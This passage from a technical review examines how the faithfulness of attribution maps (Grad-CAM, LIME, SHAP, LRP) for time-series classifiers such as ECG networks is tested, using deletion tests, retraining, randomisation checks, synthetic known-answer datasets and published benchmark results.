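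For integrated gradients on electricity demand data, Kendall's tau between maps of the same signal shifted by a few steps was 0.85 for an LSTM, 0.06 for a convolutional network and 0.03 for a transformer. On a wine dataset it was 0.92, 0.05 and 0.11. The shift therefore gave an almost unrelated map for the convolutional network and the transformer. Two methods may still agree on each frame if the network really does treat the positions differently, but neither map then describes the signal in general.

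The LSTM's high scores do not necessarily mean that its maps reflect the signal. Balestra and colleagues also observed that the latest time steps tended to get the most relevance, and a map that brightens towards the end would be perfectly consistent under this test whatever the signal contained.

Agreement can also come from training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree. The resulting maps are easier to use together, but their agreement is poor evidence that they are right because it was partly a training goal.

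### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know. They picked Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

Sarpong and Commey instead propose a short procedure based on the principle that a disagreement between methods is informative about the network only if the methods share the same reference choices. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects those choices. For the four methods on an ECG, the checks are as follows.

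1. **Same output.** All four maps have to explain the same number, such as the logit difference between atrial fibrillation and normal rhythm, whatever their default settings are.

2. **Same units.** The maps need a common grid, such as 20 half-second segments. For LRP and Deep SHAP, the user adds up the signed relevance of all time steps and leads in each segment. For Grad-CAM, the user averages the scores whose centres fall inside the segment. Because Grad-CAM has no negative scores, the other maps need their negative segment totals set to zero before a comparison with it.

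Coarse maps remain coarse after this step. *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (2026) compares five methods on sleep recordings, one of which produces 718 scores that the software stretches to 3,000 points. According to the paper, this limits the map's precision in time however good the explanation is, and partly distorts the ranking against methods that score every point.

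3. **Same replacement.** LIME, Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP should all use the same replacement series, and the two SHAP versions should treat hidden parts in the same way, either independently or with realistic filling. For LRP, the user can shift the signal as Rezaei and Liu do, so that the desired reference becomes zero. In case B, subtracting 2 from the signal and changing the bias from +1 to −5 to compensate leaves f at 1. Basic LRP then gives each gap step a relevance of 2, where before it gave nothing. The total is 6 rather than 1, because the new bias takes −5, but the map now points at the gap.

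4. **Estimation error.** LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP need a second run with another random seed, and preferably one with many more model runs. Suppose two SHAP runs correlate at 0.64 with each other and two LIME runs at 0.49. If the noise in the runs is independent, SHAP and LIME would then correlate at only about 0.56 even if their true scores were identical, since the expected value is the square root of 0.64 × 0.49. A measured correlation of 0.5 would be hardly any evidence of a real difference.

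A disagreement is worth reporting as a difference between the methods only if it remains after all four checks. The order of the checks is also practical, since the first three need little computing time and the fourth can need a lot.

The comparison by Kraft and colleagues passes the first three of these checks, because DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP explained the same moment, on the same grid, with the same kind of noise as a reference. GradientSHAP averages over random draws, so rerunning it with more draws would show how much of the weak agreement over time is sampling noise. The depression study's comparison of Deep SHAP with the other methods fails at the third check.

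Some differences will survive every check. In case A, Grad-CAM's hill stays wider than the bump because each of its scores covers three time steps. This is a known property of the method and doesn't mean that either map is wrong. The differences that matter are those where one map marks a segment and another leaves it blank. More maps won't settle these, since several methods can share the same blind spot, as three did in case B. Changing one gap step and running the network again settled that case.

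## Testing whether a map is faithful

In the gap example, changing one time step and running the network again showed which maps had missed the evidence. A deletion test does the same across a whole dataset. It replaces parts of each signal in order of relevance and records how the network's output changes.

### Deletion in two orders

For one recording and one map, the test has four steps:

1. Divide the signal into regions, such as stretches of 25 time steps, and give each region the average relevance of its values.
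2. Replace the most relevant region, run the network and record the probability of the class it originally predicted. Then replace the next region as well, and continue until half the signal is gone. The recorded probabilities M₁, M₂, …, Mₘ form the most-relevant-first curve.
3. Restore the recording and repeat from the least relevant region upwards. This gives the least-relevant-first curve L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ.
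4. Average the gap between the curves: DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ).

DS is the degradation score, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the highly ranked regions mattered more to the output than the low-ranked ones, zero means that the ranking made no difference, and a negative score means that the ranking is backwards. For example, suppose the network starts at a probability of 0.88:

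| Regions replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Least relevant first | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Difference | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The score is 0.47. Many studies report only the first curve, and Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, explain why that misleads. An unsuitable replacement value can push the probability to zero wherever it is inserted, so the first curve can fall steeply even if the map is poor. Reporting both curves makes the mistake obvious, because they fall together and the score is near zero.

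Šimić and colleagues also give more weight to the first few replacements:

DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³, divided by its largest possible value

Here i = 1 is the unaltered recording, where the difference is zero. The example has n = 6 and scores 0.38, which is lower than before because the curves are closest together at the start.

A method can have a high average DDS even if it works on only some recordings. Šimić and colleagues therefore also compute a consistency score, the share of recordings with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative one. If 240 of 300 recordings are positive and 60 negative, the score is 0.6. Their Consistency-Magnitude-Index is the harmonic mean of the absolute values of the average DDS and the consistency score, here 0.47, so a method that reliably ranks regions backwards gets as high an index as one that ranks them correctly. Reports of the index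 should therefore include the signs of both numbers.

A good map can still get a low score. In atrial fibrillation, the uneven rhythm runs through the whole recording, so the network may still recognise it after the most relevant stretches are deleted. Deletion with zeros also fails when the evidence is a flat stretch, as in the gap example.

### Single time steps or whole stretches

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) describes an early version of the test for time series. It replaced each time step above the 90th percentile of relevance with either zero or the series maximum minus the original value, then measured the loss of accuracy. The paper also introduced two tests that account for the order of the time steps. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) replaced both single time steps and intervals, because changing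 isolated points doesn't test whether a classifier has learned dependencies over time.

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, compared nine ways of replacing single time steps and seven ways of replacing stretches of 10% of the series. They replaced the most relevant parts of each series, increasing the share to 75%, and counted the series whose predicted class changed. On FordB, a dataset of engine sensor recordings with and without a fault, replacing the parts Kernel SHAP marked as most relevant with zeros changed 1,777 of 3,636 predictions when done at single steps and 3,472 when done over whole stretches.

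The first figure probably provides no evidence about the maps. Five other attribution methods also changed exactly 1,777 predictions in that test, as did most other single-step replacements. That is 49% of the recordings, the same share as one of the two classes. Most likely, the network assigned every heavily altered signal to the same class, so its predictions changed for all recordings of the other class, whatever the map looked like. FordA shows the same pattern, with 1,743 to 1,746 changes out of 3,601 for every method except occlusion.

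Schlegel and Keim suspect that the FordB network recognises one class by a range of values and puts everything else in the other. They also computed the maps on training data, where the network had 99% accuracy, compared with 70% on new data. Their main conclusion still holds despite these problems. The top-ranked method changed with the type of replacement, so a single type isn't enough to compare methods.

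Region size also matters. Šimić and colleagues used regions of 2.5% and 10% of the series. The larger regions lowered the index for almost every replacement, by about 0.32 for the best replacement on FordA. The ranking of the attribution methods barely changed, except that Grad-CAM did better with the larger regions. This is plausible because its maps are blurry, and it means that region size can favour coarse or fine methods.

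When a recording has several channels, the tester must also choose whether to replace them separately or together. Šimić and colleagues cut each channel into its own regions and then rank the regions of all channels together, which suits LRP. Grad-CAM usually gives all 12 ECG leads the same score, so a fair comparison with it should involve replacing all leads at once.

### The test's own replacement value

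Šimić and colleagues tried 23 ways of replacing a region, with 12 attribution methods, five network designs and five single-channel datasets. They judged each replacement by the highest index any attribution method reached with it. The table shows some of the best-scoring replacements for small regions. Wafer contains sensor readings from chip production, and the fetal ECG dataset has many classes.

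| Dataset | Network | Best replacement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | ResNet | Straight line across the gap | 0.45 |
| FordB | ResNet | Average of the stretch | 0.53 |
| Wafer | ResNet | Laplace filter | 0.46 |
| Fetal ECG | ResNet | Copy of the stretch before it | 0.81 |
| Fetal ECG | LSTM | Copy of the values on both sides | 0.77 |
| Fetal ECG | InceptionTime (convolutional) | Zero or the recording's average | 0.72 |
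| Fetal ECG | Vision transformer | Zero or the recording's average | 0.77 |

The best replacement differs between networks trained on the same data, so it depends on what each network learned. For this reason, Šimić and colleagues warn about filling gaps with a generative model, which learns from the data alone, though they did not test one.

The recommended defaults are the recording's average, zero and the Laplace filter, which replaces each value with the sum of its two neighbours minus twice the value itself. The datasets are normalised to an average of zero, so the first two give identical scores, and the Laplace filter's output is also close to zero on a smooth signal. Testing with all three may therefore be little better than testing with zeros alone.

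Smoothing the region worked poorly because it keeps the trend. On average it did no better than inserting values 100 times the largest amplitude, which Šimić and colleagues had included as a deliberately bad option. On the Wafer dataset, however, extreme values were among the best replacements.

One way to combine replacements is to average each method's ranks, weighting each replacement by the square of its highest index. In a toy example, the highest index is 0.049 for random noise and 0.451 for the recording's average, so the recording's average gets about 84 times as much weight. This reduces the influence of unsuitable replacements, but it can also favour attribution methods that resemble the test. Occlusion, for example, sets values to zero and measures the change in the output, which is almost what a zero-deletion test does.

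### Scores that differ between classes

On FordA, Šimić and colleagues found that the best replacement even differed between recordings with and without a fault. Baer, Grau and colleagues (*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, 2025) studied this effect on FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices, a seven-class dataset of household appliances. They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset and drew 300 test recordings per class. They computed attributions with the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and occlusion. They then replaced 2% of the time steps at a time, up to 50%, using six named strategies and nine constants from −2 to 2.

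Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average degradation score:

DS_c = average DS − α · Δ, with Δ = ½ |DS₁ − DS₀| for two classes

For more classes, Δ averages the same quantity over all pairs. They set α to 1. With two classes of equal size, the average minus half the difference is simply the lower of the two class scores, so DS_c is the score of the worse class. The other class's score then follows by arithmetic, as in the last column here, for occlusion maps of InceptionTime with zeros as the replacement:

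| Dataset | Average DS | DS_c | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.41 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.19 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.54 |
| ElectricDevices (7 classes) | 0.269 | 0.162 | – |

On the three two-class datasets, the whole score came from one class, and in the other class the ranking of time steps made almost no difference. The replacements with the highest average scores often had the largest gaps between classes.

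Baer and colleagues suggest that the network associates certain values with certain classes. If it treats flat signals as "normal", replacing parts of a normal recording with zeros only reinforces the prediction, however good the map is. This explanation fits the results on FordA and FordB, where a constant of 0.5 often worked best and negative constants mostly gave negative class-adjusted scores.

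They recommend reporting results per class and using replacements that push predictions towards different classes. Filling an entire recording with a replacement and running the network shows which class that replacement favours. A replacement that favours "normal" is a poor test for normal recordings. The study covers only four datasets and two convolutional designs, and it includes only one of this report's four methods, SHAP, in its gradient version.

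### Altered signals unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion tests is that the network never saw signals with holes during training, so a fall in probability may come from the unfamiliar signal rather than the lost evidence. The same objection applies to LIME and SHAP.

Comparing two orders removes only part of the problem. Distortion that affects both curves equally cancels out, but zeros distort tall waves the most, so a map that merely follows amplitude can still score well.

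#### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019, called ROAR (remove and retrain). The user computes maps for all recordings, replaces the most relevant share t of the values in both the training and the test data, and trains a new network on the result. The score is the loss of accuracy:

ROAR(t) = accuracy of the original network − accuracy of the network retrained after removing share t

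Removing the time points that a good map ranks highest should reduce performance more than removing random ones. The new network is trained on signals with gaps, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar inputs.

*Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) argues that ROAR is flawed because the retrained network need not rely on the same features as the original. Suppose two ECG leads carry the same evidence and the original network used only lead V1. A faithful map marks V1 and ROAR removes it, but the retrained network learns from the other lead and loses no accuracy. The faithful map then scores zero. ROAR therefore measures how much information was in the removed values but not in the remaining data.

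The new network can also learn to recognise a class by where data was removed, for example if the maps for that class always mark the start of the recording. The test also takes a lot of computation, since comparing four methods and a random control at five removal shares, with five random seeds each, requires training 125 networks.

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* tests maps on a committee of other classifiers. It alters the test data according to the maps and measures how much accuracy the committee loses. This makes the result less dependent on the peculiarities of one network, but the method has a similar weakness to ROAR. If the network under study relies on a recording artefact and the committee does not, a faithful map scores poorly.

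#### Training with random corruption

Turbé and colleagues keep the network under study but change how they train it. In every training batch, they replace a random share of each series, between 0 and 80%, with noise from a standard normal distribution, in blocks of one to seven time steps. The test uses the same kind of noise, so the network has already been trained on series with parts replaced this way.

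Their test replaces only values with positive relevance and measures the relative fall in the probability S:

S̃ = (S(original) − S(altered)) / S(original)

They plot S̃ against the share of the series replaced. A_top is the area under this curve when the most relevant values go first, and A_bottom is the area when the least relevant go first. A second score combines the two:

F = A_top · (1 − A_bottom) / (A_top + 1 − A_bottom)

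Turbé and colleagues call this a harmonic mean, but the formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so a perfect map scores 0.5.

The tests covered LSTM, convolutional and transformer networks on artificial data, FordA and ECGs. Maps of random numbers reached an A_top of 0.41 for the transformer on the artificial data and 0.05 for the convolutional network on the ECGs. A score of 0.3 would thus be worse than chance for that transformer but six times chance for that convolutional network, so A_top means little without a random control.

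Training only approximates the test conditions, because it places short blocks of noise at random, while a test based on a map can put the noise in one long stretch that covers every main spike. Šimić and colleagues object that retraining isn't realistic for someone who has to explain an existing model. A network that has learned to handle these blocks of noise may also rely on more of the signal than an ordinary network would, so the results may not apply to the ordinary network.

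#### Are the sizes right, or only the order?

Turbé and colleagues also test whether the sizes of the scores are right. Replacing values that hold 30% of the total positive relevance, for example, should cause 30% of the fall that occurs when all positively scored values are replaced. None of the six methods, which included several versions of SHAP, followed this rule, and Turbé and colleagues conclude that relevance works more as a ranking than as a measure of contribution.

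Even exact Shapley values can give a ratio other than 1. In the gap example, SHAP with a replacement value of 2 gives each of the three gap steps a third of the relevance, but replacing any one of them causes the whole fall, so the ratio is 3.

### Randomisation checks

A randomisation check asks whether the map depends on what the network learned:

1. Compute the map R for a recording with the trained network.
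2. Replace the network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer from the output down, and compute the map R′ for the same output.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between |R| and |R′|, and average it over many recordings.

A variant trains a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of the original network. If the maps are still highly correlated, they mostly reflect the signal or the network's design. Turbé and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some methods with attractive image maps gave results that did not depend on the model.

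On time series, a moderate correlation between |R| and |R′|, the absolute maps before and after the weights are randomized, is hard to interpret for methods that multiply by amplitude. Tall spikes in the signal remain tall in both maps, so the maps resemble each other even if the other factor has changed completely. It helps to divide both maps by the amplitude first, or to compare this correlation with the one between |R| and the raw signal.

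The check can rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that a map is right. A map of random numbers passes perfectly, because it is different every time.

Šimić and colleagues used an untrained network to check their index. On FordA, the best index for a trained ResNet was 0.45, while no replacement gave more than 0.006 for an untrained one. An untrained network still computes something that a map can describe faithfully, so they aren't quite right that its maps can only be noise. The index is more likely low because the network's output hardly changes whatever the test replaces. The result shows that the index doesn't give high scores to maps of a network that has learned nothing, but it isn't evidence that the maps depend on the weights.

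### Known-answer datasets

With artificial data, the researcher decides where the evidence goes and can check whether the map highlights it. Each series is x = n + f, where n is the background and f is a pattern that is zero outside a known window.

The usual score treats the map as a search for the window's time steps. For a threshold t, precision is the share of steps with relevance of at least t that lie in the window, and recall is the share of the window's steps that reach t. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC) sums up all thresholds. A random map gets an area of about p, the window's share of the series. The same rescaling that Gumpfer and colleagues used for their heartbeat regions sets that level to zero:

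AUC′ = (AUC − p) / (1 − p)

#### When deletion scores and known answers disagree

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used such data to find out where the differences between classes come from. They built eight two-class datasets in which each series had 150 time steps and a background of standard normal noise. The pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend, at a random position. In four datasets the pattern had an amplitude of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the other four it lasted 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

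The researchers trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on 1,000 series per dataset and explained 300 test series with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. Accuracy was at least 90%, except for InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitude, where it was 72%. The deletion test replaced the same number of time steps as the planted window contained, using either zeros or noise like the background.

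Maps scored better against the known answers for class 1, which had the stronger or longer pattern, in seven of the eight datasets, but the deletion score was better for class 0 in six. For sine waves of different amplitude, occlusion maps of the ResNet had an AUC′ of 0.31 in class 0 and 0.68 in class 1.

The two scores were also nearly unrelated for individual series, with Spearman correlations between −0.18 and 0.29 depending on dataset and class. They did agree on level shifts, where both were low, probably because the methods marked the edges of the shift instead of the whole window.

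Class 0, the weak class, usually got better deletion scores than the strong class, which is odd. Removing a weak pattern leaves plain noise, which should look more like the weak class than the strong one, so deletion should have little effect in class 0. Either the networks reacted unpredictably to the altered signals or they did not rely on the planted window alone.

There is reason to suspect that they did not, because Baer and colleagues standardised every series after planting the pattern, which changes the background too. For a level shift of 60 steps, the standardised noise outside the window has a mean of −0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.90 if the shift had an amplitude of 1, but −0.57 and 0.71 if it had an amplitude of 2. A network could therefore recognise the class from any stretch of background, in which case a map that points outside the window might be right. The experiment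 doesn't show whether the networks did this, but the possibility means that the disagreement can't be blamed on the deletion test alone.

#### What a known answer can prove

Tests with known answers assume that the network uses the whole planted window and nothing else. Turbé and colleagues and Šimić and colleagues both object that a network may need only part of the window. A map that marks three cycles of a ten-cycle wave loses recall even if the network used only those three. High precision is therefore stronger evidence of faithfulness than high recall.

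Turbé and colleagues designed a harder dataset with six channels of 500 steps, each with a slow sine wave. Two randomly chosen channels also contain a 100-step burst of a faster wave, and the other four may contain a square wave as a decoy. The class depends on whether the frequencies of the two bursts add up to at least 60. The network has to measure both frequencies, so a map that highlights only one burst has usually missed part of the evidence.

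Until recently, each research group wrote its own code to generate synthetic test series. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a Python package that generates them and records the window containing the planted feature in each one. Users choose a background, such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal pattern, and a feature for each class, which can be placed in selected channels. The package scores maps from any attribution method by the area under the precision-recall curve, the share of total relevance inside the window, the share of top-ranked steps inside it, and whether the highest score falls there. It doesn't compute maps or run deletion tests.

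Baer warns that a network may exploit unintended differences in signal statistics between the classes. Standardisation carries this risk, and the paper's example dataset is also standardised. A simple safeguard is to train a second classifier on stretches of background only. If it does better than guessing, the dataset has a shortcut, so we don't know which parts of the signal a faithful map should highlight.

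### A test protocol

For the ECG network and the four methods, a sensible test could run as follows.

1. **Fix the comparison.** All maps explain the same output and use the same regions, with all leads replaced together. Record the difference between the logits as well as the probability.

2. **Add controls.** Besides a map of random numbers, use the absolute amplitude of the signal as a map, and also the method's own map from a different patient. The borrowed map is as smooth and as sparse as the real one, so it is a fairer control for Grad-CAM than random numbers are.

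3. **Use several replacement values that really differ.** The recording's average, a copy of the neighbouring stretch and noise are a reasonable start. Plot some altered recordings, and run the network on fully replaced ones to see which class each replacement favours.

4. **Delete in both orders**, up to half the signal, with regions of 2.5% and 10%. Seven maps with three replacements need 1,050 network runs per recording. For 1,000 recordings at 1,000 runs per second, that takes about 18 minutes, plus the time to compute the maps.

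5. **Report each class separately.** Give the average score, the share of recordings with a positive score, and the gap to the best control. If a method beats the controls only for atrial fibrillation, the test supports its maps for atrial fibrillation and not for normal rhythm.

6. **Randomise the weights** and drop any method whose maps hardly change.

7. **Run at least one known-answer dataset** with the same network design. Real ECGs with a small planted notch are closer to the actual task than sine waves in noise. Check the background for shortcuts before scoring the maps.

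If the deletion scores and the known answers disagree, the next step is to check the network itself. One can remove the planted notch from a few recordings by hand, leaving the rest unchanged, and see whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the network wasn't using the notch, and a map that ignores it is correct.

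## Results on general benchmark datasets

Between 2019 and 2026, researchers tested Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and LRP on data from engine sensors, household appliances, gestures and jumps, and on artificial signals. Few studies ran all four methods. Each study chose its own networks, replacement values and software settings, so a method's rank means little without those details.

### Accuracy lost on ten datasets

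The earliest of these comparisons, *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019), tests LIME, LRP, SHAP, DeepLIFT and the plain gradient on nine datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series, and one heartbeat dataset. The researchers trained two small networks on each dataset for 50 epochs: a CNN with one convolutional layer of three filters, and an LSTM with 100 units. When a dataset's own paper supplied an architecture, they also trained that architecture, all of which were ResNet variants.

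The test replaced each time step above the 90th percentile of relevance with zero or an inverted value, or else reversed the short stretch starting there or replaced that stretch with its average. The table shows the normalised loss of accuracy, averaged over the datasets.

| Network | Alteration | LRP | SHAP | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Zero | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| CNN | Inverse | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
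| CNN | Reversed stretch | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| CNN | Averaged stretch | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| LSTM | Zero | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | Inverse | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| LSTM | Reversed stretch | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LSTM | Averaged stretch | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| ResNets | Zero | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| ResNets | Inverse | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
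| ResNets | Reversed stretch | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| ResNets | Averaged stretch | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

SHAP beat the random control in all 12 rows and LRP beat it in ten, but LIME lost to it in eight. The inverse alteration is nearly useless for ranking methods on the CNN, because altering random steps caused a drop of 0.45, about as much as the best methods (0.46 for SHAP, 0.45 for DeepLIFT and the gradient) and more than LRP. DeepLIFT scored 0.00 in all four tests on the LSTM, which looks more like a software failure than a real result.

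The researchers blame LIME's result on the large number of time steps and on its linear model. Its settings may also have contributed, but the paper does not give them. By default, LIME's standard software reports only ten nonzero scores. With that default, at least 490 of the 500 steps in a FordA series would score zero, so the 90th percentile would also be zero. The test would then alter at most ten steps for LIME but about 50 for the other methods, and LIME could do worse than altering 50 random steps however good its map was.

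The paper also doesn't state which LRP rule it used, so we don't know how the calculation divided relevance between the LSTM's gates and signals. In Arras and colleagues' tests on film reviews, that choice made the difference between good and near-random maps.

### Nine methods and no overall winner

Of the studies here, only Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, ran all four methods. They compared nine methods in 729 experiments, using two convolutional designs on six UCR datasets. The first was a fully convolutional network and the second a temporal convolutional network with residual blocks. Accuracy ranged from 67% on household appliances to 96% on gestures, with 75% and 79% on FordB. The appendix gives the settings:

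| Method | Settings |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer, scores stretched by interpolation, negative scores removed |
| LRP | Epsilon rule in every layer, with ε = 10⁻⁹ |
| LIME | 1,000 altered copies, 50 units along the time axis, kernel width 5 with cosine distance |
| Kernel SHAP | 1,000 altered copies, 50 units along the time axis |

#### Grad-CAM in two deletion tests

Löffler and colleagues ran two deletion tests. In the first, they replaced up to 20% of the input values one by one, in order of relevance, and Grad-CAM and a close variant scored above average. In the second, they replaced one continuous stretch around the highest relevance score, and the same two methods scored comparatively low. The researchers suspect that important features in many time series don't form one continuous stretch.

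The fully convolutional network's design suggests a further reason. Its last layer keeps only the largest activation over time, whereas most such networks average them. Each position in that layer covers 15 time steps. If the layer has one channel per class, as the description suggests, each logit depends on a single window of 15 steps. When that window is replaced, the logit takes the next-largest activation, so the output may barely change.

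Grad-CAM scores every position where the class activation is positive. The gradient is zero outside the window that produced the largest value, and so is LRP if it passes all relevance through that value. The deletion order for these two methods is therefore arbitrary after the first 15 steps, which gives Grad-CAM an advantage when the test replaces 100 of 500 steps. The temporal network's scores were similar, so this can be the whole explanation only if that network pools in the same way.

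Random maps also scored a relatively high 0.57 in the value-by-value test for the temporal network on FordB. Löffler and colleagues take this as a sign that the other methods' deletion scores are not entirely reliable.

#### LRP after randomising the weights

LRP failed the randomisation check because it often produced similar maps after the researchers randomised the network's weights. LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient and integrated gradients passed.

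With ε = 10⁻⁹ in every layer, LRP is practically the basic rule, which Samek and colleagues recommend only for simple functions, such as those in the top layers. The failure is therefore weak evidence about LRP with different rules at different depths. Multiplication by amplitude doesn't fully explain the failure, because integrated gradients with a zero baseline also multiplies by amplitude and passed.

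#### LIME and noise

LIME's maps changed a lot when the researchers added small amounts of noise to the input, and they differed widely between recordings of the same class. Kernel SHAP's maps also differed widely within a class, but they were fairly robust to noise, as were those from LRP and Grad-CAM.

LIME's kernel had almost no effect at these settings. If the hidden parts are replaced with zeros, the cosine distance D between a recording and an altered copy is at most 1. With σ = 5, the weight exp(−D²/σ²) then never falls below 0.96, so all copies count about equally and the method is no longer local. Still, LIME had one of the three best combined results for deletion and randomisation on FordB with the temporal network. Grouping the time steps into 50 units may explain why it did so much better than in 2019.

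#### Training and labelled segments

Training choices also changed the scores. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and penalties on large weights hardly affected accuracy on FordA. A small amount of dropout gave better value-by-value scores than the weight penalties on all three datasets tested, while a penalty on squared weights raised the scores for continuous stretches on FordA and FordB. Two benchmarks can therefore rank the same methods differently if only one of them uses dropout.

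Löffler and colleagues also tested networks that label every time step of a recording from an electric screwdriver. On a convolutional network with a decoder, Grad-CAM put nearly all its relevance inside the labelled segments, but as with the ultrasound maps, a layer so close to the output may mostly reproduce the prediction. Kernel SHAP's relevance looked random. The sensor has nine channels, so hiding each separately would give 450 units with about two runs each. No method worked reliably on the LSTM.

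#### A benchmark on planted signals

Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023), in *XTSC-Bench*, likewise found that no method was best overall. Their benchmark has 60 single-channel and 60 multi-channel artificial datasets of 50 time steps. They trained a small ResNet and a small LSTM on each dataset and kept only networks with an accuracy above 90%. Two of the methods they tested, GradientSHAP and LEFTIST (an adaptation of LIME to time series), belong to the families compared here.

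The faithfulness measure correlates the summed relevance of a set of values with the change in output when the test replaces them. LEFTIST scored lowest, and most of the other methods had similar scores. Höllig and colleagues attribute LEFTIST's low score to its surrogate model, since the other methods use the network's gradients or measure its response directly. LEFTIST also gives the same score to every step in a segment, which could lower its result when the test sums the scores of individual values. All methods were worse at finding the planted evidence when the data had several channels.

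### SHAP estimators far apart

Turbé and colleagues applied their deletion test mainly to versions of SHAP, using noise that the networks had been trained on. The table gives A_top, where higher is better. The ECG task is to detect right bundle branch block from averaged heartbeats.

| Network | Data | Shapley sampling | GradientSHAP | Deep SHAP | Kernel SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
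| LSTM | Artificial | 0.554 | 0.392 | 0.439 | 0.291 | 0.302 |
| LSTM | FordA | 0.380 | 0.283 | 0.296 | 0.207 | 0.181 |
| LSTM | ECG | 0.348 | 0.262 | 0.156 | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| CNN | Artificial | 0.757 | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.335 | 0.312 |
| CNN | FordA | 0.499 | 0.419 | 0.487 | 0.247 | 0.214 |
| CNN | ECG | 0.341 | 0.357 | 0.465 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| Transformer | Artificial | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.362 | 0.407 |
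| Transformer | FordA | 0.650 | 0.382 | 0.330 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| Transformer | ECG | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.539 | 0.150 | 0.156 |

Shapley sampling ranked first or tied for first in every row except the CNN on ECGs, where Deep SHAP ranked first. Deep SHAP did better than GradientSHAP in all three CNN rows and worse in all three transformer rows. Kernel SHAP scored below the random control in four rows and never more than 0.033 above it.

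Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP estimate the same quantity, and in this study both replaced removed values with the average of each time step across recordings. Their maps would agree with enough model runs, so the gap between them probably reflects the number of runs. The artificial series have six channels of 500 steps, or 3,000 values, so a single random ordering in Shapley sampling takes about 3,000 runs. Kernel SHAP can be computed with any number of runs.

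Turbé and colleagues used Captum, a software library that by default runs Kernel SHAP with 25 altered copies of the input and Shapley sampling with 25 orderings of the input values. If they kept these defaults and scored each value separately, Kernel SHAP ran the model 25 times and Shapley sampling about 75,000 times. Kernel SHAP would then have estimated 3,000 unknowns from a regression with 25 equations, which can't do much better than chance.

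GradientSHAP and Shapley sampling matched closely on the transformer with artificial data, but scored 0.382 and 0.650 on FordA. They also used different baselines, since GradientSHAP, like Deep SHAP, took its replacement values from 50 random test recordings. The gap on FordA could therefore come from the estimator or the baseline.

In one ECG example on the transformer, Shapley sampling highlighted a compact region, almost entirely in one lead, that matches a sign cardiologists use for this disease. Kernel SHAP's map was sparse, with no clear region. Doctors normally check several leads, so Turbé and colleagues take the reliance on one lead as a sign of possible weaknesses in the network.

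*Time to Focus* (2022), a broad comparison of attribution methods, found that most methods correlated highly with one another, but Kernel SHAP again did not, and neither did the masking method Dynamask. Methods that alter the input did slightly better in the deletion test, and gradient methods did better at predicting how far the output changes.

### Rankings from a committee of classifiers

SHAP does much better in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (2024), which scores segments instead of single values. The paper's framework, AMEE, uses a committee of up to five classifiers and four types of replacement. It rescales the committee's loss of accuracy for each dataset, so the best map gets an explanation power of 1 and the worst gets 0.

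The researchers ran AMEE on 15 UCR datasets. They applied LIME and SHAP to ROCKET and to MrSEQL, which looks for symbolic patterns. Neither model is a deep network. They used GradientSHAP to explain a ResNet.

| Map | Average explanation power | Datasets where it was best | Datasets where it was below random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on ROCKET | 0.84 | 7 | 1 |
| SHAP on MrSEQL | 0.73 | 4 | 3 |
| GradientSHAP on ResNet | 0.56 | 2 | 6 |
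| LIME on MrSEQL | 0.55 | 0 | 7 |
| LIME on ROCKET | 0.41 | 0 | 5 |
| Random | 0.37 | 0 | – |

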